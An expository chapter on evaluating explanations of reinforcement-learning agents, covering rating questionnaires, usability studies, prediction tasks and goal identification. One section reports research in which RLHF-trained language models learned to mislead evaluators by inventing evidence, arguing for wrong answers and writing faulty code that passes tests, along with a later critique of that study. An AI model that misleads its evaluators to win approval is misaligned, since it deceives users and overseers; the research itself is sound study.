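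*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Hoffman and colleagues, contains the best-known rating statements for explainable AI. Its Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements. In four of them, people rate whether the explanation gives them an understanding of how the software works and whether it is satisfying, sufficiently detailed and complete. In the other four, they rate whether it tells them how to use the software, serves their goals, shows how accurate the software is and lets them judge when to trust it. Ratings of the last two need care because people are reporting their own knowledge, which a researcher could test. Someone who strongly agrees that an explanation shows when to trust an agent may still trust it at the wrong moments.

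The same authors' trust scale is a separate instrument. *Features of Explainability* (2022) prints a version for an app, with eight statements such as "The outputs of the app are very predictable". One of them, "I am wary of the app", is scored in reverse. A high total isn't a good result in itself, because another statement includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and anyone who strongly agrees with that about a fallible agent is mistaken.

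The trust scale also assumes that "the participant has had considerable experience using the XAI system" (XAI is short for explainable AI). Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) decided against using the scale in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* because their participants were new to the agent and spent only about 20 minutes with it. The same objection would apply to any short online study.

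Tambwekar and Gombolay instead used a technology-acceptance questionnaire. This type of questionnaire, which dates back to work by Davis in 1989, is meant to predict whether people will adopt a technology from how useful and easy to use they find it, their attitude to it and their intention to use it. The two researchers took a version written for electronic government services, which also covers trust, and replaced "e-service" with "explainable agent". One of its 16 statements became "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance". Because the reworded statements cover the agent and its explanation together, a person who dislikes the agent's driving may mark down a good explanation.

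Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha to show that the statements on a scale belong together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of statements. If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest, their totals vary widely, the fraction shrinks and α approaches 1. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used Hoffman's statements to measure satisfaction and a different questionnaire to measure trust. It reports an α of 0.73 for the trust statements and 0.68 for the distrust statements. These figures show moderate consistency, but they don't show that the statements measure trust, since eight rewordings of "I like this agent" would score close to 1.

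Careless wording can bias any of these instruments. The question "How much did the explanation help you understand why the agent turned right?" is leading because it assumes that the explanation helped and asks only how much. A neutral question is "How easy or difficult was this explanation to follow?", with answers from "very difficult" to "very easy". Agreement scales can also bias ratings upward when every statement is favourable, since some people agree with most statements a researcher gives them.

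### PolicyExplainer, a small usability comparison

In a usability session, a researcher watches people use an explanation and asks them about it. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) ran such sessions for PolicyExplainer, a program that uses diagrams to answer three kinds of question about an agent: why it took an action, why it didn't take another, and when it takes a given action. They recruited ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning. The agent was a taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger on a grid of 25 squares.

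Each student used both PolicyExplainer and a baseline that answered the same questions in text. The researchers varied the order, trained students on each interface and set nine trials per interface. Students said when they thought they understood the agent's reason, and afterwards rated the explanations on a seven-point scale.

PolicyExplainer won by about as much as ten people can show. The researchers used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every rating of one interface with every rating of the other, here 100 pairs. Its statistic U counts the pairs in which the text came out ahead, with a tie counting half. For ease of understanding U was 0, since nobody gave PolicyExplainer less than 6 or the text more than 5. For the statement that the explanations "helped increase trust in agent" it was 2, because one student gave the text a 6. (The test assumes that different people rated each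 interface, which wasn't so here. But all ten found PolicyExplainer easier to understand, and if each had been equally likely to favour either interface, so one-sided a result would have had a chance of 2 in 1,024.)

The difference is real for students like these, in this comparison, but the baseline limits what else we can conclude. Its text came from a 2017 method that lists every condition under which the agent acts as it does, and Mishra and colleagues expected it to produce long, cumbersome sentences. Students with PolicyExplainer could also consult other panels, which displayed the taxi's position, its expected rewards and its route. The students therefore rated a rich interactive display above exhaustive text, and a short, well-edited sentence might have scored much better than that text did. Students took 40 to 59 seconds on average with PolicyExplainer, depending on the question.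 The timings can't settle the matter, because several students gave up on the text and its averages therefore leave out some of its worst failures.

Nobody checked whether the students who said they understood actually did. PolicyExplainer also draws its answers from a decision tree that imitates the agent, and students who had never seen the policy could not have noticed where the tree differed from the agent. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the visual approach promotes trust and understanding better than the text, but their data support this only for self-reported trust and understanding.

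The participants' comments may be the most useful part of the sessions. The students spent ten minutes exploring PolicyExplainer while thinking aloud, which means voicing their thoughts as they worked. All ten found the most interesting case to be a robot that could carry two boxes but always delivered them one at a time. One student said the "why not" question was the feature that made the program's purpose clear.

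The researchers also worked for several weeks with three specialists in HIV and vaccines, using an agent that recommends drugs. In some sessions, a researcher operated the program while the specialist decided what to look at. One specialist saw a cluster of similar states and took it to mean that the agent had learned to give similar patients the same drugs. Altering the patients' data could test this hypothesis. Other comments were about the design. One specialist wanted confidence values instead of Q-values, and another wanted more annotations for people who don't know computer science. Three people are enough to find faults like these, but far too few to show how common an opinion is.

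### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay measured opinion and performance in the same people, so their study can show where the two differ. They recruited 231 participants online and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway, which was controlled by a decision tree three levels deep. The tree came from a collection of 200 driving policies that people had specified for earlier work, so the car was a stand-in for a trained agent.

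Each participant received the policy in one of four formats:

- the tree itself, as a diagram
- basic text, which a template generated from the tree
- modified text, with simpler wording and indentation
- a program, written as if-else statements

All four stated the same rules, and those rules controlled the car. The explanations were therefore equally faithful, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

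Participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. The same policy drove the car in both cases. They then saw four eight-second clips, predicted what the car would do next in each, and stated their confidence. They made the predictions again with the explanation in front of them, then filled in the questionnaire.

The researchers counted correct answers and also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

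score = Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_bδ_b

The first sum covers the four predictions made with the explanation, and the second covers the four made before it. Each δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and each c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. If someone gets two right and two wrong before the explanation, at a confidence of 0.6, the second sum is 0. If they then get three right and one wrong with the explanation, at a confidence of 0.8, their score is 1.6. Someone with three right answers at both stages also gains if their confidence rises, even though their predictions are no more accurate, so the number of correct answers is a useful check.

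The tree had the largest advantage over text on both measures. In a regression that controlled for earlier performance, people given the tree made about 1.3 more correct predictions out of four than people given the modified text, and about 1.1 more than people given the basic text. On the confidence-weighted score, people given the tree scored 2.5 higher than people given the modified text, and people given the program scored 1.4 higher than the modified-text group.

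In the questionnaire, participants rated the modified text significantly more useful than either the tree or the program, even though it had done worse. They rated only the program lower for ease of use. Trust did not differ significantly between formats.

A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have picked the modified text, which was the wrong choice if the aim was to help people predict the car's behavior. But the design doesn't quite show that people prefer explanations that are bad for them, because each participant saw a single format, so nobody chose text over a tree. The usefulness statements also don't specify a purpose, and a participant might have been thinking of riding in the car, for which a few readable sentences could be enough.

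The less computing experience participants had, the better the modified text did relative to the tree and the program, in both predictions and ratings. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience, about a dozen per format, and they assessed it themselves, so the direction of this effect is more credible than its size. Whether participants described themselves as visual or verbal learners had no significant effect on any measure.

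People whose opening video showed the car succeeding had a better attitude to the agent than people whose video showed it crashing, but they did not find it significantly more useful or easier to use, and their prediction scores were no better. The video may also have affected trust, but the data violated an assumption of the statistical test, so Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no firm conclusion. A study that compares ratings of two explanations should at least make sure that both groups have seen the agent do equally well.

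### Goals, length and numbers attract high ratings

If ratings don't follow performance, it helps to know what affects them. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain what a blue car did in short animated traffic scenes. Depending on the question, participants described the car's actions, explained them in terms of its goal, said what had influenced it, or said what change to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated 986 of the explanations. The plain descriptions were not rated.

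The raters judged whether each explanation was satisfying, complete and sufficiently detailed, three of the qualities on Hoffman's scale. These ratings correlated so strongly (above 0.8) that the researchers averaged them into one measure of quality. Raters also judged how much each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this rating was the best predictor of rated quality and trust. To confirm this, the researchers removed one predictor at a time from their statistical model and compared the AIC, a measure of fit for which lower is better. The AIC for quality was 14,262 without goals, compared with 14,139 without road layout and traffic laws and 14,108 without the actions of other vehicles.

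One explanation of why a car stops at a crossing mentioned obeying the law and keeping pedestrians safe, and it averaged 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" averaged 2.06. The ratings did not depend on whether the writer had been told about a "self-driving car" or a "car".

The evidence that people prefer explanations that mention goals is partly correlational, because the same people judged how much an explanation mentioned goals and how good it was. The experimental evidence is less clear-cut. Explanations written in answer to the question about goals scored higher than those about changes to the scene, but explanations of what had influenced the car did too, by almost the same margin. In earlier experiments with a simple program that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, people instead preferred explanations such as "if the person had drunk less" to plain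 statements of causes. People may prefer explanations that mention goals mainly when the machine seems to have goals.

Longer explanations also earned higher ratings. The ratings don't measure faithfulness, because the scenes were animations with no learned policy for an explanation to match. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that ratings can diverge from people's ability to predict a system.

Numbers also impress people. In *The Who in XAI* (2021), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues showed people videos of three robots fetching food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. All three performed the same actions, taken from a single Q-learning agent, and differed only in their commentary. The first gave reasons in ordinary language, and the second announced its actions, as in "I will stand still". The third displayed the agent's Q-values as a column of unlabelled numbers, with no indication of which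 number belonged to which action.

The participants were 96 students on a university AI course, who had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, and 83 people from an online job site with no knowledge of AI or programming. They ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how much confidence they had in each. The students ranked the robot that gave reasons first on all five. They also ranked the robot that showed figures as more intelligent than the one that announced its actions, although both did exactly the same things. The online participants showed no significant preference on intelligence, even though one robot gave reasons and another showed unexplained figures.

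The two groups trusted numbers for different reasons. One participant without an AI background thought the robot was intelligent because its output was impossible to understand. Students tended to see signs of a calculation and felt they could use the figures if the robot failed, even though nobody had told them what the figures were. Ehsan and colleagues found that the students were more prone to trusting numbers than the other group. The groups also came from different places, so knowledge of AI may not explain the whole difference, but the result is a good reason not to treat experts' approval as a safeguard.

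There is a further irony in the rankings. The Q-values were the only commentary taken directly from what determined the robot's actions. The favourite, at least among the students, came from a translation program that learned to produce plausible reasons. Rankings also have a limit of their own here: participants had to place the robots first, second and third without ties, so a first place doesn't show that anyone thought the explanation good. (Ehsan and colleagues cite evidence that even placebic explanations can produce trust.)

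### What happens when approval becomes the reward

A designer can deliberately build in features that people like, but training can also produce them unintentionally. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is therefore rewarded for whatever sways the raters. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models gave higher scores to long answers, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from this training.

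A model may learn to convince people instead of being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage at hand, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The researchers knew which outputs were correct and compared the evaluators' verdicts on outputs from before and after the model's training.

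| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. They also argued for wrong answers more consistently, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained models' faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought to write. The evaluators were still making an effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

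Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Neither network had much information except how persuasive an argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the first row of the table with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

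Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings, although they found that the programming task also cut off about a third of its prompts. When they reintroduced the missing information problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the short passages can't explain everything. Wen replied that limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. They dispute how strongly the experiment shows it in ordinary training.

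If anything, the flaw makes the experiment more relevant to explanations of agents. A person who rates an explanation for the turn at the junction is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage, because both have the argument but not the facts that would confirm it. If developers used such ratings to train a system to explain agents, the training would encourage it to mention goals, write at length and perhaps add figures. Developers could guard against this by giving raters a way to check each explanation, or by rewarding correct predictions of the agent's behaviour instead of approval.

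### The case for asking anyway

People ignore explanations they strongly dislike using, however faithful those explanations are. One participant in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study received a text explanation but felt better suited to visual material, and went back to guessing from the video without using the explanation. Another called the program "functionally useless", and a third complained that it made them doubt their first choice when it should have reassured them. Several students in the PolicyExplainer study abandoned the text.

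A prediction test would record participants' poor scores but wouldn't show whether they had misread the explanation or never read it, and these problems need different fixes. Effort ratings and a short interview can distinguish the two with little extra work. A low rating is often more informative than a high one, because people will probably stop using an explanation they find exhausting, but they may enjoy one without understanding it.

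A low rating is worth collecting again after people have had some practice. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that people might come to accept a format they disliked at first, and propose studies over several days to find out. They also describe work by Silva and colleagues (2024) on an assistant that adapted its explanations to each person. People inappropriately went along with the assistant less often when it balanced their preferences against their performance than when it considered only their preferences.

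## Testing whether people can predict what the agent will do

Someone who understands the Ms. Pacman agent should be able to predict which way it will turn at a junction they haven't seen. Researchers call this a prediction task. Unlike a rating, a prediction can be marked right or wrong.

### Setting the test

A typical study has five steps:

1. Participants watch the agent play, and some of them also see explanations of its moves.
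2. The researcher takes the explanations away or leaves them in view.
3. Participants see new states.
4. For each state, they pick the agent's next action from a list.
5. The researcher runs the policy on the same states and counts the matches.

Gyevnar and Towers formalize the question as whether people can predict π(s), the agent's action, given a policy π, a state s and an explanation E. A prediction is correct if it matches what the agent does, even when a better move exists. The states need to be new to the people tested, who could otherwise answer from memory.

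Whether participants can see the explanations during the test largely determines what the study measures. If an explanation of the test state stays on the screen, participants only have to read it correctly, as in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study, where they had the driving rules in front of them. This is a fair test of an explanation that people will have available when they use the agent. If the researcher takes the explanations away, participants have to apply what they remember to a new case, which is a better test of their mental models. But a low score is then harder to interpret, since they may have misunderstood the explanations or just forgotten them.

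If participants can see the explanation while they make their prediction, it must not name the action, or they could simply read out the answer. Reward bars can also reveal the answer. Anyone who has learned that the agent takes the action with the highest total can compare 8 with 6 and answer "right" without looking at the ghosts. One solution is to explain some states and test participants on others. In an example from Gyevnar and Towers, participants study the Q-values of a soldier's actions in several scenarios and then predict the soldier's move in another.

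It also helps to know how well people could predict at the start. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured each person's accuracy before and after showing explanations. They worked with classifiers of text and tables, where researchers call this kind of prediction test forward simulation. Practice alone might raise the second score, so the design still needs a group that gets no explanations.

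Some researchers now let language models make the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models to test how well a model's explanations predict its behaviour. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can make predictions without using the explanation. People can also do this by guessing or relying on common sense.

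### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a participant knows the answer in a fraction k of the states and guesses evenly among the options in the rest. Their expected accuracy is k + (1 − k) × chance. Solving for k gives the usual correction:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With four possible moves, the chance level is 25 per cent, so an accuracy of 70 per cent gives a chance-corrected score of (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. With two moves, the same accuracy gives (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40. Guessing would produce a score of 0. A score well below 0 means that people were wrong more often than if they had guessed, usually because they shared a false expectation.

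The formula's result is only as accurate as the figure used for chance. If two of the four moves would run Ms. Pacman into a wall, nobody will choose them, and the true chance level is closer to 50 per cent.

### When the agent plays as a person would

Correcting scores for guessing doesn't help with people who predict that the agent will do what they would do themselves, because they aren't guessing. If the agent acts as a person would in 80 per cent of the test states, someone who knows nothing about it can score 80 per cent. With four options, the corrected score is still 0.73.

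The remedy is to include enough states where the agent departs from what people expect, and to report those separately. Here are three imaginary participants who each predict 50 moves:

| Participant | 40 expected moves | 10 unexpected moves | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the agent | 40 right | 0 right | 80% |
| Has learned from the explanations | 40 right | 5 right | 90% |
| Has learned, but now doubts easy cases | 35 right | 5 right | 80% |

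The second participant's total makes a large gain look modest. The third participant has learned as much about the agent's unusual moves as the second, but has the same total as someone who has learned nothing.

Before the study, researchers have to decide in which states the agent's action is unexpected. They can ask a separate group of people who have never seen the agent to predict what it will do. If researchers instead compared the explanation and control groups only on states that the control group got wrong, the control group's bad luck would count as an effect of the explanations. The test should also include states where the agent acts as expected, or participants will learn to give whichever answer seems odd.

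### Fourteen decisions by a tank

The study of saliency maps and reward bars by Anderson and colleagues illustrates the problem. The agent controlled a tank and had to attack one of four surrounding objects, such as forts and cities. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage. The 124 participants were students, none of whom was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course.

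At each of 14 decisions, participants first saw only the map and the score. They clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither, depending on their group. Each prediction therefore tested what they had learned from earlier explanations.

The significant gain from combining maps and bars was in participants' final written descriptions of the agent's method (p = 0.005 against the control group). Researchers marked each description for four ideas, each worth 25 per cent: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, prefers to attack enemies, and prefers large, healthy targets. Of the 46 people who mentioned maximising the score, 36 had seen reward bars. The bars more or less display that idea, and it is true of almost any reinforcement learning agent, so part of the gain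 may come from participants picking up vocabulary rather than understanding this agent better.

Only eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a flaw in the agent's Q-values. The values included large penalties for harming friends, even for attacks on enemies. These penalties were left over from training, when the agent sometimes attacked at random.

The predictions showed no comparable benefit, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. In four of them, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. In several others, where the agent did something counter-intuitive, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In one of these, an enemy tank threatened a friendly city. Most people expected the agent to attack the tank, but the agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, and 77 per cent of participants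 were wrong.

In another case, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who saw only reward bars predicted wrongly. If about 30 people had been guessing at random, the chance of them all being wrong would have been roughly 1 in 5,600, so they must have shared a wrong idea of the agent. Some participants said they were putting themselves in the agent's place. One wrote, "I'll attack the enemy, not my ally".

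Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same experiment in more detail. For three of the agent's decisions, people with both kinds of explanation predicted worst and the control group predicted best. One control participant predicted one of these correctly by noting that the agent's target had the lowest health of the enemies. People with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen, and they ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. They also had more saliency maps to read than the group with maps alone, so the effect of combining explanations can't be separated from the effect of having more to read.

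Reward bars did seem to help with enemy tanks. In all three decisions that involved a tank, both groups with bars did better than both groups without. Anderson and colleagues still consider it unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent overall, and they warn that the effects in such different situations would have "canceled each other out" if pooled. Pooling causes the same problem for the third imaginary participant in the table above.

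### What StarCraft players build next

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that explanations can help people predict what an agent will do. The agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a game in which players construct buildings, raise an army and destroy their opponent's units and buildings. The explanations came from a causal graph, a diagram of how each action affects quantities such as the number of supply depots or destroyed enemy units. The researchers drew the arrows by hand, and a program learned the strength of each effect while the agent trained. If a participant asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the explanation is that a supply depot is more desirable because more depots help the agent reach its goal of destroying more units and buildings.

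The study had 120 online participants in four equal groups. One group saw only video of the game. A second got simpler explanations, which said that an action was likely to increase some relevant quantity. A third got the causal explanations, and a fourth got a more detailed version with smaller actions added to the graph. Participants watched five clips, and the three groups given explanations could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. Four of these predictions required a chain of causes participants had already seen, with different numbers, and the other four required combining chains.

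A right answer earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong answer none, for a maximum of 16. Madumal and colleagues also report scores with no points for "I don't know", from which it is possible to work out how many predictions were right:

| Group | Mean score out of 16 | Right predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 | 5.45 (68%) |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 | 5.05 (63%) |
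| Relevant quantities | 8.97 | 4.47 (56%) |
| Video only | 8.53 | 4.23 (53%) |

The causal explanations did significantly better than video alone (about 1.2 more right answers out of eight, p = 0.006) and than the simpler explanations (p = 0.034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either, so there was no sign that the extra detail helped. People did slightly worse on the clips that required combining chains.

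The scoring scale makes the control group look better than it was, since someone who always answered "I don't know" would have earned 8 points. But the two sets of scores differ by the equivalent of six answers out of 960, so hardly anyone answered "I don't know". Correcting for guessing matters more. Participants had three options, but it is unclear from the study's description whether "I don't know" was one of them. If they chose among three actions, the corrected scores are 0.29 for video alone and 0.52 for causal explanations. If they chose between two, the scores are 0.06 and 0.36, which would mean that people who only watched the video learned almost nothing.

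Madumal and colleagues did not separate expected from unexpected moves. Participants' experience of StarCraft did not correlate significantly with their scores, which is weak evidence that knowing the game did not help them, but the study used a simplified version of the game. Common sense about what an army needs could still have helped every group.

Participants' ratings again differed from their prediction results. Participants rated causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the simpler explanations. But those given causal explanations did not rate their own understanding significantly higher, even though it had improved. Trust did not differ significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case more trust would have been a bad result.

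### A first guess that is always wrong

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) addressed participants' intuition directly in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. In their study, a red triangle crosses a small grid to reach a green square by one of two routes. The researchers arranged the first round so that every participant's prediction was wrong. Participants then saw the right answer, and most also saw an explanation. Afterward, they made two more predictions on new grids, and the researchers counted only those two.

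An experiential explanation is a sentence about the route the participant expected. For example, a participant might read that going down would take the agent past dangerous blue obstacles and that going up "feels safer". To generate these explanations, the researchers train one extra network per source of reward, alongside the agent, to estimate how strongly that source affects each state. Other participants saw a heat map of Q-values, a comparison of the average Q-values along the two routes (for example, 9.85 and 9.69), or no explanation.

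In the later versions of the paper, 86 per cent of people given experiential explanations got both predictions right, compared with 67 per cent given the Q-value comparison, 63 per cent given the heat map and 55 per cent given no explanation. Guessing would get both right 25 per cent of the time. Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. Judging by the percentages, each group had about 20 people, so the lead over the Q-value comparison was four people.

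The wording of the sentence may account for much of this lead. It named the blue obstacles, whereas with the map and the averages, people had to work out which objects mattered. Anyone who learned the rule "avoid blue" had an advantage in the next two rounds, and simply telling people "Blue is dangerous" might have worked just as well. That would still be evidence for short explanations that mention objects, but not for the networks behind them.

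Those networks are partly faithful to the agent. Their combined values indicated the agent's action 72 per cent of the time on the grid, and more than 90 per cent in states where the influence of a reward was strongest. A later version of the paper adds Crafter, a survival game in which the agent must gather materials and make tools in the right order. There, the combined values differed from the agent's own by about 3 per cent on average.

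### Predicting a team

When several agents work together, a person may care less about each move than about which agent does which task, and in what order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studied teams in which every agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. Since the agents don't share a clock, the order of two tasks can vary from one run to the next. The paper's explanations therefore distinguish what must happen from what may happen. For example, one says that "Task B *may* need to be completed" before two robots can start task C.

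Two studies that first appeared in 2025 had 20 and 21 participants, recruited through university mailing lists. In both, each person used a new method for explaining the behavior of multiple agents and a baseline. The baseline applied a single-agent method to each agent separately and put the results side by side or merged them. In the first study, participants answered six questions, such as whether one task must always come before another, with each kind of policy summary. They got 4.25 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline.

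In the second study, participants looked at a map of a search-and-rescue mission alongside an explanation and predicted what the robots would do. They scored between 2.2 and 3 standard deviations higher with the new explanations on all three types of question: when robots do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do afterwards. These differences are very large for a study with human participants.

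A sample of 21 is large enough to detect differences of that size, especially when each person is compared with themselves, but it is less clear what produced the differences. Participants answered only two questions of each type with each method, and the baseline could leave out how one robot's task depended on another's. The experiment also had no condition without explanations, so we don't know how well people would have done with the map alone. It shows that people can use information about a team when it is in front of them. It is weaker evidence about the rescue workers Boggess and colleagues have in mind, because the participants' average age was 24.

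### Several actions, the worst action and changes to the state

Researchers can make the test harder to pass on intuition by asking people to predict more than the next action. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking for the next N actions. With four possible moves, the chance of guessing three in a row is 1 in 64. But someone who is right about each move 80 per cent of the time will get five in a row right only about a third of the time, if the errors are independent, so it is better to mark each move separately. *CausalXRL* (2026) avoids this problem with multiple-choice questions about what will have happened after a few steps in MicroRTS, a small strategy game.

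Researchers can also ask participants which action the agent rates lowest. At a crossroads, a Ms. Pacman agent that hunts ghosts and one that earns the most reward by dying quickly might both head for the ghosts. But the hunter might give its lowest Q-value to an empty dead end, and the other agent to the corridor where it would survive longest. A participant who correctly predicts both the best and the worst action probably understands something about the agent's values. However, researchers need Q-values or something similar to mark the answers, and an agent's estimates for actions it has rarely tried may be poor.

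The most informative question to ask participants may be what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Participants look for a state s′ where π(s′) ≠ π(s), or where π(s′) is a particular action. They can choose from a list of changes, such as removing the nearest enemy or moving a bridge, or edit the state themselves. The researcher then checks the answer by running the policy on the altered state. Checking that a change works is easy, but proving that it is the smallest one that works takes a lot of computation, so a list is more practical. This test can't be used to evaluate counterfactual explanations, because they contain the answer.

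Hase and Bansal used the reverse of this question, which they call counterfactual simulation. They showed people an input, the model's output and an explanation, then changed the input and asked them to predict the new output. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped with this task. A good question of this kind would be what the agent does at the junction once the energy pill is removed. If the agent hunts ghosts, someone who had only learned that it tends to turn right would predict the wrong move.

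### Predicting the move without knowing the goal

In most prediction tasks, people still predict a single action, and they can get it right without knowing the agent's goal, as the four Ms. Pacman agents at the junction show. Gyevnar and Towers add that a developer might have to go through hundreds of explanations of single actions and still miss the larger plan.

Some evidence supports this worry. When Towers and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's goal, the two explanations that focused on its next action did worst. People were right 28.7 per cent of the time with a description of the best action and 22.5 per cent with SARFA saliency maps, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four goals. A researcher who chose explanations by how well they reveal the next action could therefore choose ones that reveal almost nothing about the goal. People who predict actions well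 may still know the goal, depending on which actions they had to predict.

Suppose the pill is on the left and most of the dots are on the right. An agent that collects dots should go right, while one that hunts ghosts should go left to get the pill, so a correct prediction is evidence about which goal the participant thinks the agent has. Someone who predicts well across many such states either knows the goal or knows something else that leads to the same predictions in those states. To find such states, a researcher needs a good idea of which goals people might confuse.

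Prediction tasks also take less preparation than tests of goals, because they need only the agent that people are going to use, not several agents with different reward functions. The agent's next action may be what matters to a supervisor who has a second to decide whether to take over. Predictions can also expose gaps in understanding that other questions miss. People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the tank's strategy better than the control group did, but in some decisions they were the worst at predicting what it would attack.

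## Testing whether people can identify an agent's goal or find its faults

Besides predicting which way the Ms. Pacman agent will turn, someone debugging it may want to know whether it is pursuing the dots or the ghosts, or whether there is something on the screen that it can't see. For most agents, nobody knows the answers for certain, so researchers can't use those agents to check whether people's answers are right. They instead build agents whose goals or faults they already know.

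### Building agents with a known answer

To test whether people can identify an agent's goal, researchers can train several agents in the same game on different reward functions, show people one of them with an explanation, and ask which reward function it was trained on. They can also plant a fault, for example by hiding part of the screen from an agent, and ask people to pick out the faulty agent or say what is wrong with it.

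Researchers need to write the answer key carefully, because an agent's learned behaviour may differ from the goal its reward function defines in training. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), Ms. Pacman agents earned 1 point for a dot, 5 for an energy pill and between 20 and 160 for each blue ghost. An agent trained on these unmodified rewards concentrated on dots, the least valuable item, because the maze contains so many of them. A key based on the reward values would have marked the right answer wrong, so the researchers watched each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games before deciding what it preferred.

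A planted fault has to affect the agent without being obvious to a viewer. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) wanted to give a Space Invaders agent a blind spot. In this game, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at rows of aliens and shelters behind barriers. When the researchers hid half the screen, the agent played only in the other half, which anyone could see. When they hid the bullets, it spent most of the game under the barriers. Hiding the barriers had no effect because the agent learned where they were. When they hid the aliens, it never learned to play well. They finally hid the agent's own ship. After a long training run, this agent scored almost as well as a normal one and was hard to pick out by eye.

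### Four goals and four explanations in Ms. Pacman

The 2025 study by Towers and colleagues is the most direct test of whether explanations reveal an agent's goal. They used the four agents from the junction example, each trained for a different goal: eating dots, hunting energy pills and blue ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They recruited 100 people online in North America and the UK. Each question paired a game screen with an explanation of one agent's decision, and participants chose which of the four goals that agent had.

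Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, making 400 answers per kind. Two of these covered the agent's future: the training video of a similar moment, and the reward forecast in words and a plot. The other two, a one-sentence action description and a SARFA saliency map, covered only its next move. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, and the third column applies the usual correction for it:

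| Explanation | Right answers | Corrected for guessing | People with at least 3 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 37% | 44 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 13% | 9 |
| Action description | 28.7% | 5% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | −3% | 5 |

If all 100 people had guessed every time, about five of them would have got at least three right.

The reward forecast looks worse in the results for individual goals than in the average. People identified the agent that loses lives 50.5 per cent of the time, but the other three only about 30 per cent of the time. The agent that loses lives is the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by a minus sign in the forecast.

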